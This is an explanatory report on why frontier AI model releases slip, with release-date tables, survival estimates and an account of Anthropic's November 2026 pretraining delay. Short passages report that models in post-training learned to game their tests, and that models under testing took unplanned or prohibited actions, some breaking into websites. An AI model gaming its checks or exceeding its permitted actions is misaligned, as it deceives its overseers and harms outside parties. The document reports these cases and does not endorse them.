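# Why frontier AI model releases slip: announced dates, actual dates and the reasons given

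## The stages from training to general release, and which delays are counted

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A few companies build most of them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google (the maker of Gemini). Training can take months, and all of these companies take some time between finishing a model and releasing it. The company's own staff usually use the model before anyone else does. The public may hear about it long before release, shortly before, or only on the day it comes out.

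A "delayed" model may be one that already works but will reach customers later than planned, or the delay may be to a computing job that nobody outside the company had heard of, which will start in January instead of November. Anthropic announced both kinds of delay on a single day in November 2026, and much of the press treated them as one. The order in which companies build a model and let people use it helps explain the confusion.

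### From pretraining to the last country

The first stage is pretraining, in which a training program adjusts a neural network's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output) until the network predicts an enormous quantity of text and other data well. The run uses a large cluster of specialised chips for weeks or months. It can be delayed if the cluster isn't ready, if another project needs the same chips, or if the run goes badly and has to start again. A developer that doubts its own security also has a reason to delay pretraining, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

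Post-training turns this raw predictor into a model that follows instructions, refuses some requests and carries out long tasks. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for passing tests. A capable model can learn to game those tests. Insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI told the news site Axios in November 2026 that this was one of their main worries, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah. A developer that finds its model gaming the tests has to fix them and train further. A developer may also stop at this stage because the new model does not improve enough on the old one.

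Internal deployment comes next, when the developer's own staff and systems start to use the model, for instance to write code or run experiments. This is risky because the model can reach the company's systems and sometimes systems outside it. According to an Agence France-Presse article in Daily Sabah, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported since July 2026 that models under testing took unplanned or prohibited actions, and some of these models broke into websites. A developer that cannot yet monitor a model well enough may limit it to a few staff or a few kinds of task.

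Some models may never get past this point. The Axios sources described a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, though an Anthropic spokesperson responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The internal–public gap is the difference in capability between a developer's best internal model and its best public one, and it is reportedly large at both companies. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, another summary of the Axios report, described the unreleased models as far more capable than the public ones, citing the unreleased Claude that helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

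Outside testers, such as government institutes or METR, a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour that the developer missed. Their findings can send a model back to post-training. Outside testing has begun to extend into earlier stages. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators with employee-like access should examine training pipelines as well as finished models, and committed Anthropic to this at once. He called it the key step for verifying any promise to slow down (Amodei, 2026).

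In a limited preview, the developer gives selected outside users access before everyone else. A preview can last a long time if customers find faults that testers missed, if the developer lacks the serving capacity (computing power for running the model for users, as opposed to training or research) for a wider release, or if it trusts only vetted users with what the model can do.

General availability begins when any ordinary customer in the developer's home market can use the model or buy access to it. Access is usually through an app, such as ChatGPT, and an API, the interface programmers use to build the model into their own software. If they open on different days, the earlier opening marks general availability, as long as anybody can sign up.

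A shortage of serving capacity can also stop a model at this stage, as can weak misuse classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and answers for harmful use. Sometimes the developer decides at the last moment that the model isn't good enough. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", the company's head of safety systems said (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, so delays at the first and last stages overlapped.

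A model often reaches some countries later than others, because of local law or because the developer chooses to open one market at a time. Opening a model to different groups of users at different times is called staged access. A customer in Warsaw may reasonably feel that a model is late when a customer in Chicago has had it for a month, but the model has already reached general availability.

In practice, the stages overlap. Post-training often continues while staff already use an earlier version, and a large developer has several models at different stages at once. Amodei's later proposals for legislation, as Mathur summarised them in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, would require companies to assess the risks before training a new frontier model and before deploying it internally. They would also let regulators block training, internal use or commercial release.

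### Three ways to time one model

The announcement-to-release lag is the number of days from the public announcement of a named model to its general availability. Slip is the number of days by which general availability misses a date the developer gave publicly. Hidden lag is the time between first internal deployment and general availability, and outsiders usually learn it only later, if at all.

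These stages can be far apart. Suppose a company's staff start using a model named Heron on 2 February. On 10 March the company announces Heron, opens a limited preview to forty firms and promises general availability by 15 April. But ordinary customers in its home country don't get access until 6 May, and customers in the European Union don't get it until 3 June.

| Measure | Start | End | Days |
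|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 15 April (promised date) | 6 May | 21 |
| Announcement-to-release lag | 10 March (announcement) | 6 May | 57 |
| Hidden lag | 2 February (first staff use) | 6 May | 93 |

Heron was released three weeks later than promised, eight weeks after its announcement and three months after staff first had it. The European date does not affect these figures, and a journalist could honestly base a story on any of them.

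Slip is the measure closest to what people mean by "late", but it depends heavily on how the company phrased its promise. If the company had said "in April", the fair deadline would be April 30 and the slip would shrink to six days. If it had said "this spring", Heron would be on time. If it had given no date, the slip would be undefined rather than zero, because there would be no promised date to measure from.

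The announcement-to-release lag has a different weakness, which is that it depends on when the company chooses to announce. If the company had first announced Heron on the morning of 6 May, the lag would be zero, but customers would have got the model no sooner. Hidden lag avoids this problem because it is measured from something the company did rather than from an announcement, but outsiders can seldom find it out. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches commentary critical of Anthropic, gives a real example. It reports that Amodei wrote on X in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. The public learned of this delay months after it ended. If February is when staff first had the model and June is when ordinary customers did, the hidden lag would be roughly four months.

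Statisticians call a case censored when the model is still unreleased at the time of the count, so only its minimum delay is known. On 20 April, for example, Heron was still unreleased, and an observer would know only that its announcement-to-release lag was at least 41 days and its slip at least five days. Leaving out censored cases makes companies look more punctual than they are, because the longest delays are the most likely to be unfinished. This affects the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases and is where a sensible forecast starts.

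### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law on frontier AI and described steps Anthropic had voluntarily taken towards them. The steps included delaying training, pausing some releases and limiting internal use.

Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", according to a paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. (Moving the start from November to January could mean a delay of anywhere from 32 to 91 days, so "at least six weeks" is the firmer part of the statement.) Amodei said the next generation called for a higher standard of security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend) than the company had at that time. He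 said the delay was not caused by a safety or security incident, or by credible concern about one. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Both reasons fit this stage better than a later one. A thief can take the weights of a half-trained model, so the defences have to be in place before training begins. The measures Mathur listed include highly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models and fixes for more than 18,000 security issues that Anthropic had found in its internal systems. The company is also reworking its pretraining data to improve alignment, which is hard to do once the model has trained on that data. More than 100 technical employees are moving to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

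Separately, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found below the standard that more capable models require. He added in brackets that this meant "pushing back some model launches". He did not name any models in that passage or say how long the pause lasted. The pause evidently did not stop every release, or did not last long, because Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 had come out on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. His wording leaves open whether those two were among the delayed launches or the pause started after their release.

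The limit on internal use applied to one unnamed frontier model. Anthropic delayed the model's "full" internal deployment and restricted what staff could do with it while testing continued and the company strengthened its monitoring and controls. Amodei again did not say how many weeks the delay lasted.

The release pause and the limit on staff use must apply to models that already existed, and the six weeks to one that did not. A model whose pretraining begins in January has no trained weights the previous November, so employees cannot use it and there is nothing to release, with or without a misuse classifier.

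Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, an article for the trade site CyberScoop, treated the release pause, the limit on internal use and the training delay as a single measure. Johnson wrote that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model and limiting employees' use of it, and that this gave researchers six more weeks to build safeguards. The six weeks came from the training delay, not from the release pause or the internal limit. Yet Johnson also quoted Amodei's statements about the pause and the limit, which refer to paused models in the plural and don't mention six weeks.

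Many other outlets also presented the delay to pretraining as a delay to release, mostly in their headlines. Fortune's headline was *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Most readers would take the headline *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) to mean a later launch, although the article correctly described a change to pretraining. HuffPost Greece reported in the headline of *Anthropic* (2026) that the new Claude's release had been postponed to January, and explained only in the closing paragraph that pretraining is usually the first stage of developing a product. CoinGape made the worst error in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* (2026), where it mistook the start of training for the release, which it dated to January 2027.

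The news agencies reported the six weeks more accurately. The Associated Press, in a story carried by the Pittsburgh television station WPXI, reported a delay in training and explained that pretraining is its initial stage. Agence France-Presse, in the Daily Sabah article, also reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining. But both stories left out the release pause, which was likely to affect customers first. CNN's report, which Scripps News ran, opened with the release pause and gave the training delay separately. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, covered both the pause and the delay, and added that nothing already on sale was affected.

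A forecaster who believed CoinGape would expect a new Claude in January 2027, but that is the earliest month in which Anthropic plans to begin pretraining it, and every later stage would still have to follow. Anthropic had named no successor and given no launch date, so there is no earlier date to which a forecaster could add six weeks. The eventual release may not be delayed by exactly six weeks either. Rojas cited a footnote in which Amodei wrote that smaller-scale research was continuing and would let the company make up some of the delay, though far from all of it. An extension in January would add to the delay.

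None of the three measures counts the training delay, because there was no named model, promised release date or internal deployment to measure from. The release pause adds to the hidden lag of whichever models it held back. It would add to their announcement-to-release lag only if Anthropic had announced them, and to their slip only if it had promised a date. The internal limit is harder to classify, but hidden lag runs from first use by staff, so restricted use is enough to start it, even if full deployment comes weeks later.

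The essay also described a waiting period that does not in itself delay a new model's release to customers. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it in research aimed at making later models more capable, which might slow the model after next. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Safety and security work can go ahead as soon as the company approves the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

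Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, but, as Tech Trenches pointed out, Anthropic had already disclosed it on 26 October in its S-1, the document a company files with the US regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic wrote there that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". Axios also mentioned a pretraining delay in its report of 24 November. Amodei added the two months and the figure of at least six weeks.

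It is harder to say whether the delay hurt Anthropic much. Tech Trenches' main complaint was that nobody outside the company saw the November start date before it moved. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have turned its computers to post-training anyway, and the public record does not rule this out. Tech Trenches did accept that something had moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The filing is better evidence that there was a delay than of the exact dates.

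### Questions to put to a delay story

1. Which model? "Latest" and "next" are different models, and an article may cover two or three without naming any of them.
2. Which stage? Look for the noun that follows "delayed" in the company's own sentence: pretraining, internal deployment, general release.
3. Which users have to wait? Staff, preview customers, everybody at home and customers abroad can all be waiting for different things.
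4. Which promised date did the company miss, and where did it give that date in public? Copy the exact wording, since "in April" and "by 15 April" produce different slips.
5. Who said so? A filing or a signed statement outranks a reporter's paraphrase of it, and where a quotation and the headline above it disagree, go with the quotation.

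## How often announced models ship late

Most leading AI models go on sale the day their developers announce them. This was true of 17 of the 24 models that six large developers announced or promised between January 2025 and early December 2026. Two of the 24 missed a release date that their developer had given publicly. Both were from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Musk had given the dates himself.

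The overall rate of slips is therefore about 8%. But people had to wait for seven of the 24, and three of those had still not been released at last report. These seven are much more relevant than the other 17 to forecasting a model that is already overdue, or that its developer has shown but not released.

### Published counts

Nobody seems to have published a count of releases against promised dates, so the count below is this report's own. The closest dataset is in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The paper covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and finds that 11% came late or not at all to the EU, and 7% to the UK. It measures lateness from the American release, so a model released in the US and the EU on the same day would count as on time even if it came out a year after its promised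 date.

Segreto (2026) dated 67 flagship releases by seven developers from March 2023 to 16 July 2026 in *The Release Clock*, including 24 in 2025 and 23 in 2026. These figures help to check how many ordinary launches a list of delays has missed, but Segreto recorded only when models came out, so the dataset leaves out promised models that never appeared. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that release records should track separate milestones for each model.

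### The inclusion rule

The count includes models at or near the top of their developer's range that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek announced or promised by name between 1 January 2025 and 5 December 2026. It excludes smaller or stopgap models, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-4.5. It also excludes models meant only for vetted users, because they had no planned general release that could be late.

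The count excludes two versions of Grok, xAI's model, because their release dates are uncertain. Musk gave targets of late May 2026 for Grok 4.4 and August 2026 for Grok 4.6, but it is unclear whether Grok 4.4 came out at all, or when Grok 4.6 did. If both were late, the number of slips would rise from two in 24 to four in 26, or 15%.

The deadline is the last day that the wording of the promise fairly allows. "Before the end of this year" means 31 December. For looser wording, the deadline is two weeks after the promise for "days", two months for "weeks" and a year for "months". These allowances are generous, and a stricter reader could reasonably halve them. The first deadline stands even if the company later gives another, because otherwise a company could avoid ever being late by continually announcing new dates.

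A model with a single recorded date and no earlier dated promise counts as a same-day launch. This label can depend on whether two names refer to the same model. Musk promised Grok 3.5 for early May 2025, but xAI released Grok 4 instead, on 9 July. Grok 4 was about two months late if it was Grok 3.5 renamed. Otherwise, xAI dropped Grok 3.5 and launched Grok 4 almost without notice. The table treats models with different names as separate, so it lists Grok 4 as a same-day launch.

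### The models people had to wait for

On 12 February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that GPT-5 was still months away, the news site PYMNTS reported. OpenAI released it 176 days later, on 7 August. PYMNTS also noted that GPT-5 was originally expected in mid-2024, but that was not a public commitment, so GPT-5 counts as on time.

The wait for Behemoth, Meta's largest Llama 4 model, has been much longer. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes on the models, Meta previewed Behemoth on 5 April 2025, the day it released two smaller models, Scout and Maverick. PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Meta first planned to release Behemoth that April, then in June, and then in the autumn at the earliest, and that it postponed the release because the model had not improved enough. Behemoth missed two internal deadlines, but Meta's leaders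 had not given a public date from which to measure a slip. It was still absent from Segreto's list in July 2026.

Grok 5 is the clearest example of a missed date. Musk wrote on 7 August 2025 that it would be out "before the end of this year", but that autumn he told an investment conference that xAI was aiming for the first quarter of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large* (2026). xAI missed that target too. In June 2026 the Swedish news site Omni wrote in *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* ("The forgotten question amid the hype") that xAI had delayed the model several times and that no outsider knew when it would come. The next target was the end of 2026, according to CometAPI, a company that resells access to models. On 10 November 2026, when the model was 314 days past his original deadline, Musk said it should beat a rival Claude model within "2 or 3 months", as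 reported in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

Grok 4.5 was released weeks late. At the start of May 2026, Musk scheduled it for release in four to five weeks, according to MindStudio's *xAI's Grok Roadmap* (2026), which sets the deadline at 5 June. On 25 May he said the underlying model had finished training and was two to three weeks from release, in a post quoted by BASENOR's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026). On 28 June it was only entering a private test at SpaceX and Tesla, two of his other companies, according to Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). The public release followed in July. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), a paper on how fast AI research goes out of date, puts the announcement on 16 July, the latest date that fits the other reports.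 Because the exact day is uncertain, the table gives a range.

OpenAI made two promises in 2026 and kept both. It opened GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June, and its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) promised general availability "in the coming weeks". Ordinary customers got the model on 9 July, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026). The US government had asked for the limited start, and a Reuters story on TechCentral accurately reported that OpenAI was delaying the full launch. The delay was real, but it was not a slip, because OpenAI had not previously given customers a date.

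GPT-6 Astra shipped even faster. OpenAI gave it to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). An update to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6* reported that subscribers on the $20 plan had it a day later. They could use it only in ChatGPT's tools for coding and longer jobs, and Notebookcheck found that the ordinary chat window still required a more expensive plan. Anyone could buy that plan, so 4 September counts as the date of general availability, though someone who only wanted to chat on the $20 plan might call the model late.

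GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't fit any of the usual patterns. OpenAI first discussed its release publicly on 28 September, when it announced that it was holding the model back, and Beaumont's report gave no new date. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, according to *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* by the newsletter writer thezvi. OpenAI seems to have skipped 6.1 Astra.

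### The table of dates

The dates of the 17 same-day launches come from sources of uneven quality. *Think Fast* (2026), a paper that tests how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning, lists only the month for several Claude models. The missing days don't affect the count, because the lag of a same-day launch is zero whatever the date. The exact days for early 2026 come from *AI Model Release Timeline* (2026), an anonymous page, and the GPT-5.5 date comes from TestingCatalog (2026), a site that tracks AI products. The AI consultant Alan D. Thompson keeps a timeline of Grok releases.

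A dash means the model had no public target date or never came out. A plus sign marks a censored case, where the days are counted up to the last report that the model was still unreleased.

| Model | Announced or promised | Promised for | Generally available | Lag (days) | Slip (days) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | no date | same day | 0 | – | *Think Fast* |
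| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 Apr 2025 | no date | same day | 0 | – | *The Llama 4 Herd* |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | no date | same day | 0 | – | *Think Fast* |
| Grok 4 | 9 Jul 2025 | no date | same day | 0 | – | Thompson |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | no date | same day | 0 | – | *Think Fast* |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 Nov 2025 | no date | same day | 0 | – | Thompson |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | no date | same day | 0 | – | *Think Fast* |
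| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | no date | same day | 0 | – | *AI Model Release Timeline* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | no date | same day | 0 | – | *AI Model Release Timeline* |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | no date | same day | 0 | – | *AI Model Release Timeline* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr 2026 | no date | same day | 0 | – | *Think Fast* |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | no date | same day | 0 | – | TestingCatalog |
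| DeepSeek V4 Preview | 24 Apr 2026 | no date | same day | 0 | – | *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | no date | same day | 0 | – | *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 Sep 2026 | no date | same day | 0 | – | IBTimes UK |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | no date | same day | 0 | – | IBTimes UK |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | no date | same day | 0 | – | thezvi |
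| GPT-5 | 12 Feb 2025 | "months" | 7 Aug 2025 | 176 | 0 | PYMNTS; Altman's post; OpenAI's launch |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5 Apr 2025 | no date | not by 16 Jul 2026 | 467+ | – | *The Llama 4 Herd*; Segreto |
| Grok 5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 31 Dec 2025 | not by 10 Nov 2026 | 460+ | 314+ | IBTimes UK; IBTimes UK |
| Grok 4.5 | 1 May 2026 | 5 Jun 2026 | 29 Jun to 16 Jul 2026 | 59–76 | 24–41 | MindStudio; Prokerala; *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* |
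| GPT-5.6 | 26 Jun 2026 | "coming weeks" | 9 Jul 2026 | 13 | 0 | OpenAI; Notebookcheck |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | "coming days" | 4 Sep 2026 | 1 | 0 | Axios; 9to5Mac |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 Sep 2026 | no date | apparently skipped | – | – | Beaumont; thezvi |

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, switched it off for everyone after a US government order of 12 June, and restored it on 1 July. Its lag ends at the June launch, so it doesn't include the interruption.

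### On-time shares and median lags

The next table sorts the cases by how the public first heard of them. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra each appear in two rows because OpenAI previewed both models and gave a written promise with each preview. GPT-6.1 Astra is not in the table.

| Kind of announcement | Models | On time | Median lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched the same day | 17 | 17 of 17, with no date to miss | 0 days |
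| Shown as a preview | 3 | 2 of the 2 with a deadline | 13 days |
| Promised by the company for a stated time | 2 | 2 of 2 | 7 days |
| Predicted by an executive | 3 | 1 of 3 | 176 days |

These groups are very small, so only the contrast between the top and bottom rows deserves much weight. No company document in the table commits to a calendar date. OpenAI said "days" and "weeks", and only Musk gave firm deadlines.

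Two of the 24 models, or 8%, shipped late. Leaving out the same-day launches and counting only the five models with some kind of public deadline would raise the share to 40%. The true share may be lower than 8%, since late models get more press than punctual ones and are easier to find. Segreto counted 47 flagship releases from January 2025 to mid-July 2026, about three times as many as the table has for that period. If none of the missing releases was late, the two Grok slips would be about 4% of the total.

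The rate is low partly because companies say little in advance. Anthropic made nine of the 17 same-day launches, and their lags of zero leave out any time it held the models back. Fable 5, for example, uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, according to the Reuters story, so the roughly four months that Anthropic held Mythos back may apply to Fable 5 too.

OpenAI's record has a similar gap. Axios reported that the company had slowed GPT-6 Astra's release to add safety testing, but the table shows a wait of one day. (OpenAI had also said earlier that week that Astra was coming soon, and counting from then would add up to three days.)

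The count also leaves out models for which only the API is late, though this is a real delay for developers. In 2026 Meta's AI chief told developers to expect an API for the company's newest model "soon". Mint reported that nearly two months later Meta had put off the release several times and, according to people familiar with the matter, had no planned date. A Meta spokesman then said the company planned to release it that month.

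### Some earlier launches

Several of the best-known waits came before the period the count covers. The dates below come from the companies' own announcements and launches, except for Grok 3's launch date, which comes from Thompson.

| Model | Shown or promised | Promised for | Generally available | Lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | 6 Dec 2023 | early 2024 | 8 Feb 2024 | 64 |
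| Sora (OpenAI) | 15 Feb 2024 | no date | 9 Dec 2024 | 298 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | Jul 2024 | end of 2024 | 19 Feb 2025 | about 7 months |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 20 Dec 2024 | shortly after the end of January 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 117 |

Gemini Ultra was due early in the year and arrived on time, on 8 February. Sora, a video generator, took the longest of the four models to be released, but OpenAI had set no deadline when it unveiled the model.

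OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 later than announced. When the company showed it in December 2024, Altman said that a smaller version, o3-mini, would come around the end of January and the full model shortly after. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January. In February, Altman announced that OpenAI would fold o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it on its own, but he later changed his mind, and o3 came out in April, about two and a half months after o3-mini.

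Grok 3 slipped by 50 days according to Thompson's date, but by 99 days according to Epoch AI's *Grok 3*, a page in the research group's database of models, which gives the release as 9 April 2025. The later date is probably when xAI opened the API. Slips from two databases are comparable only if "release" refers to the same event in both.

People remember these launches because the waits were long, so these cases are weak evidence of how often waits occurred or whether developers used to make people wait longer. For example, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and released its largest version 264 days later, according to Commey.

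### Models that have not arrived

Four of the seven waits ended in a release, with lags of 1, 13, 76 and 176 days, counting Grok 4.5 at 76. Their median of about 45 days is too low as a summary of all seven, because it leaves out Grok 5 and Behemoth, which had each been pending for more than 450 days.

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard remedy in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958). Medical researchers use it to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. In this setting, to survive means to remain unreleased. The estimate S(t) is the share of models still unreleased t days after their announcement:

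S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for every release day up to t

On each release day, n is the number of models still unreleased just beforehand and d is the number released that day. A pending model counts toward n for as long as it has been tracked, which uses what is known about it without guessing its release date.

| Days since announcement | What happened | Waiting (n) | Released (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
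|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra released | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.86 |
| 13 | GPT-5.6 released | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.71 |
| about 34 to 60 | GPT-6.1 Astra skipped | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 76 | Grok 4.5 released | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.54 |
| 176 | GPT-5 released | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.36 |
| 460 and 467 | Grok 5 and Behemoth last seen pending | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.36 |

In GPT-5.6's row, for example, S(t) is 6/7 × 5/6 = 5/7, or 0.71. GPT-6.1 Astra then leaves the group without a release, which doesn't change S(t) but reduces the denominator to four for the next release, Grok 4.5. The median wait is the first day on which S(t) is one half or less, which is day 176, about four times the figure from the released models alone.

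The estimate is very unstable because it rests on only seven models. Without Grok 5, the median would drop from 176 days to 76. The estimate also excludes the 17 models released on the day they were announced. Including them would lower S(t) to 7/24, or 0.29, on day zero, and the median wait for all 24 models would be zero days.

Cancellation needs separate treatment. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that a model which leaves the count early had the same prospects as those that stayed. This is reasonable for a model that is merely pending, but a model that its developer has dropped for a newer one will probably never come out. If GPT-6.1 Astra counts as merely pending, the curve implies that 64% of the waiting models come out within 176 days. The actual outcomes by that day were:

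- released: 4 of 7, or 57%
- skipped: 1 of 7, or 14%
- still waiting: 2 of 7, or 29%

Simple fractions are enough here because both pending models were still pending well past day 176. When some models have been pending for only a few weeks, statisticians use the Aalen–Johansen estimator. At each time step, it multiplies the share of models still pending by the rate of each outcome, then adds the results to separate running totals for releases and cancellations.

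Behemoth could arguably move to the skipped row, because Meta has gone on to a newer model. But Meta had not publicly cancelled it as of the reports above, and a model that seems abandoned can still ship, as o3 did after OpenAI said it would not release it as a standalone model.

### The planning fallacy

The "planning fallacy," a term the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), may explain dates like Musk's. They argued that people who forecast a project think about its particular steps and neglect how long similar projects took. Their forecasts tend to resemble a best case, even when they know that their earlier plans were too hopeful.

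In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Fewer than a third finished by their own predicted date. When asked how long it would take if everything went as badly as possible, they answered 49 days on average, still a week less than they took.

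*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, describes a team Kahneman belonged to that was writing a school curriculum. Its members expected to need between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The expert already knew how other teams had fared when he made his own forecast, but he hadn't used that information. His answer also included the teams that gave up, which a list of finished curricula would have left out.

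Reference-class forecasting applies this lesson in three steps, which the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg described in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). Planners find a class of comparable past projects, establish how they turned out, and place the new project within that distribution. For rail projects, he found that planners had to raise the budget by 40% to have an even chance of staying within it, and by 57% for an 80% chance.

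Musk's forecasts fit the pattern well. The wait for Grok 4.5 was at least about two-thirds longer than the top of his range, whether counted from his 1 May or his 25 May forecast. He seems to have learned little between the two. In August 2025 he allowed 146 days for Grok 5, and more than three times as many had passed by November 2026. He had already missed his date for Grok 3 when he made the Grok 4.5 and Grok 5 forecasts. But an announced date can also be a way to promote a model. Flyvbjerg distinguished honest optimism from figures that promoters deliberately shade to win support, and a list of missed dates isn't enough to show which is the cause.

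OpenAI's punctual releases in 2026 don't fit the planning fallacy, perhaps because the fallacy concerns unfinished work, and selected customers were already using GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI promised their release. Musk promised Grok 5 before its training had begun, if Thompson's start date of September 2025 is right. A model's stage of development when the company gives a date may therefore matter more than who gives it. The main evidence against this is o3, which OpenAI had working in December 2024 but still released late.

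The method also doesn't settle which past models to compare a new one with. The rate of slips is 8% among all leading models and 40% among those with a public deadline. All three Grok models here with a firm deadline from Musk, counting Grok 3, were late. Those three are probably the closest comparison for the next Grok, despite the small sample. They would be a poor guide to the next Claude, because Anthropic is unlikely to name a date for it.

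## Models that were not ready

Sometimes a model is late because it doesn't work well enough yet. The training run may have failed or produced a model hardly better than the last one, or post-training may be taking longer than expected. In other cases, the model is finished but the software customers need to access it is not. Companies seldom admit any of this during the delay, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed employees speaking to the press.

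### Training runs that fail

A frontier training run uses thousands of chips that exchange results after each small batch of data, so one broken chip can stall all the others until engineers restart from the last saved copy. If each chip fails once every 10,000 hours on average, or a little over a year, a cluster of 10,000 chips will have a failure about every hour of running. If each failure delays the run by half an hour, the run takes one and a half times as long as planned, or three times as long if the chips fail four times as often. Failures disrupt inference, which means running the finished model for users, less than training because each copy of the model needs only a small group of chips.

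Problems training on Huawei's chips seem to have delayed DeepSeek's R2, the planned successor to its R1 model, in 2025. According to *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, 2025), a Financial Times report based on three unnamed people, Chinese authorities had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's. The report says DeepSeek had persistent technical problems training R2 on them and couldn't complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site. These problems were the main reason for the delay. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted complaints that Ascend chips were unstable, exchanged data more slowly than Nvidia's and came with inferior software. All three weaknesses hurt training more than inference.

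DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, as a preview on 24 April 2026. Chips had apparently caused trouble again. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg story, reported that DeepSeek had delayed V4 while it spent months rewriting its software to run well on Ascend. Some reports instead alleged that DeepSeek had trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, an allegation Nvidia called far-fetched, according to AFP's *Industry awaits DeepSeek's new model seen as test of China's AI*. DeepSeek did not comment when AFP asked. The industry had been waiting for V4 for months, but DeepSeek had never announced a release date.

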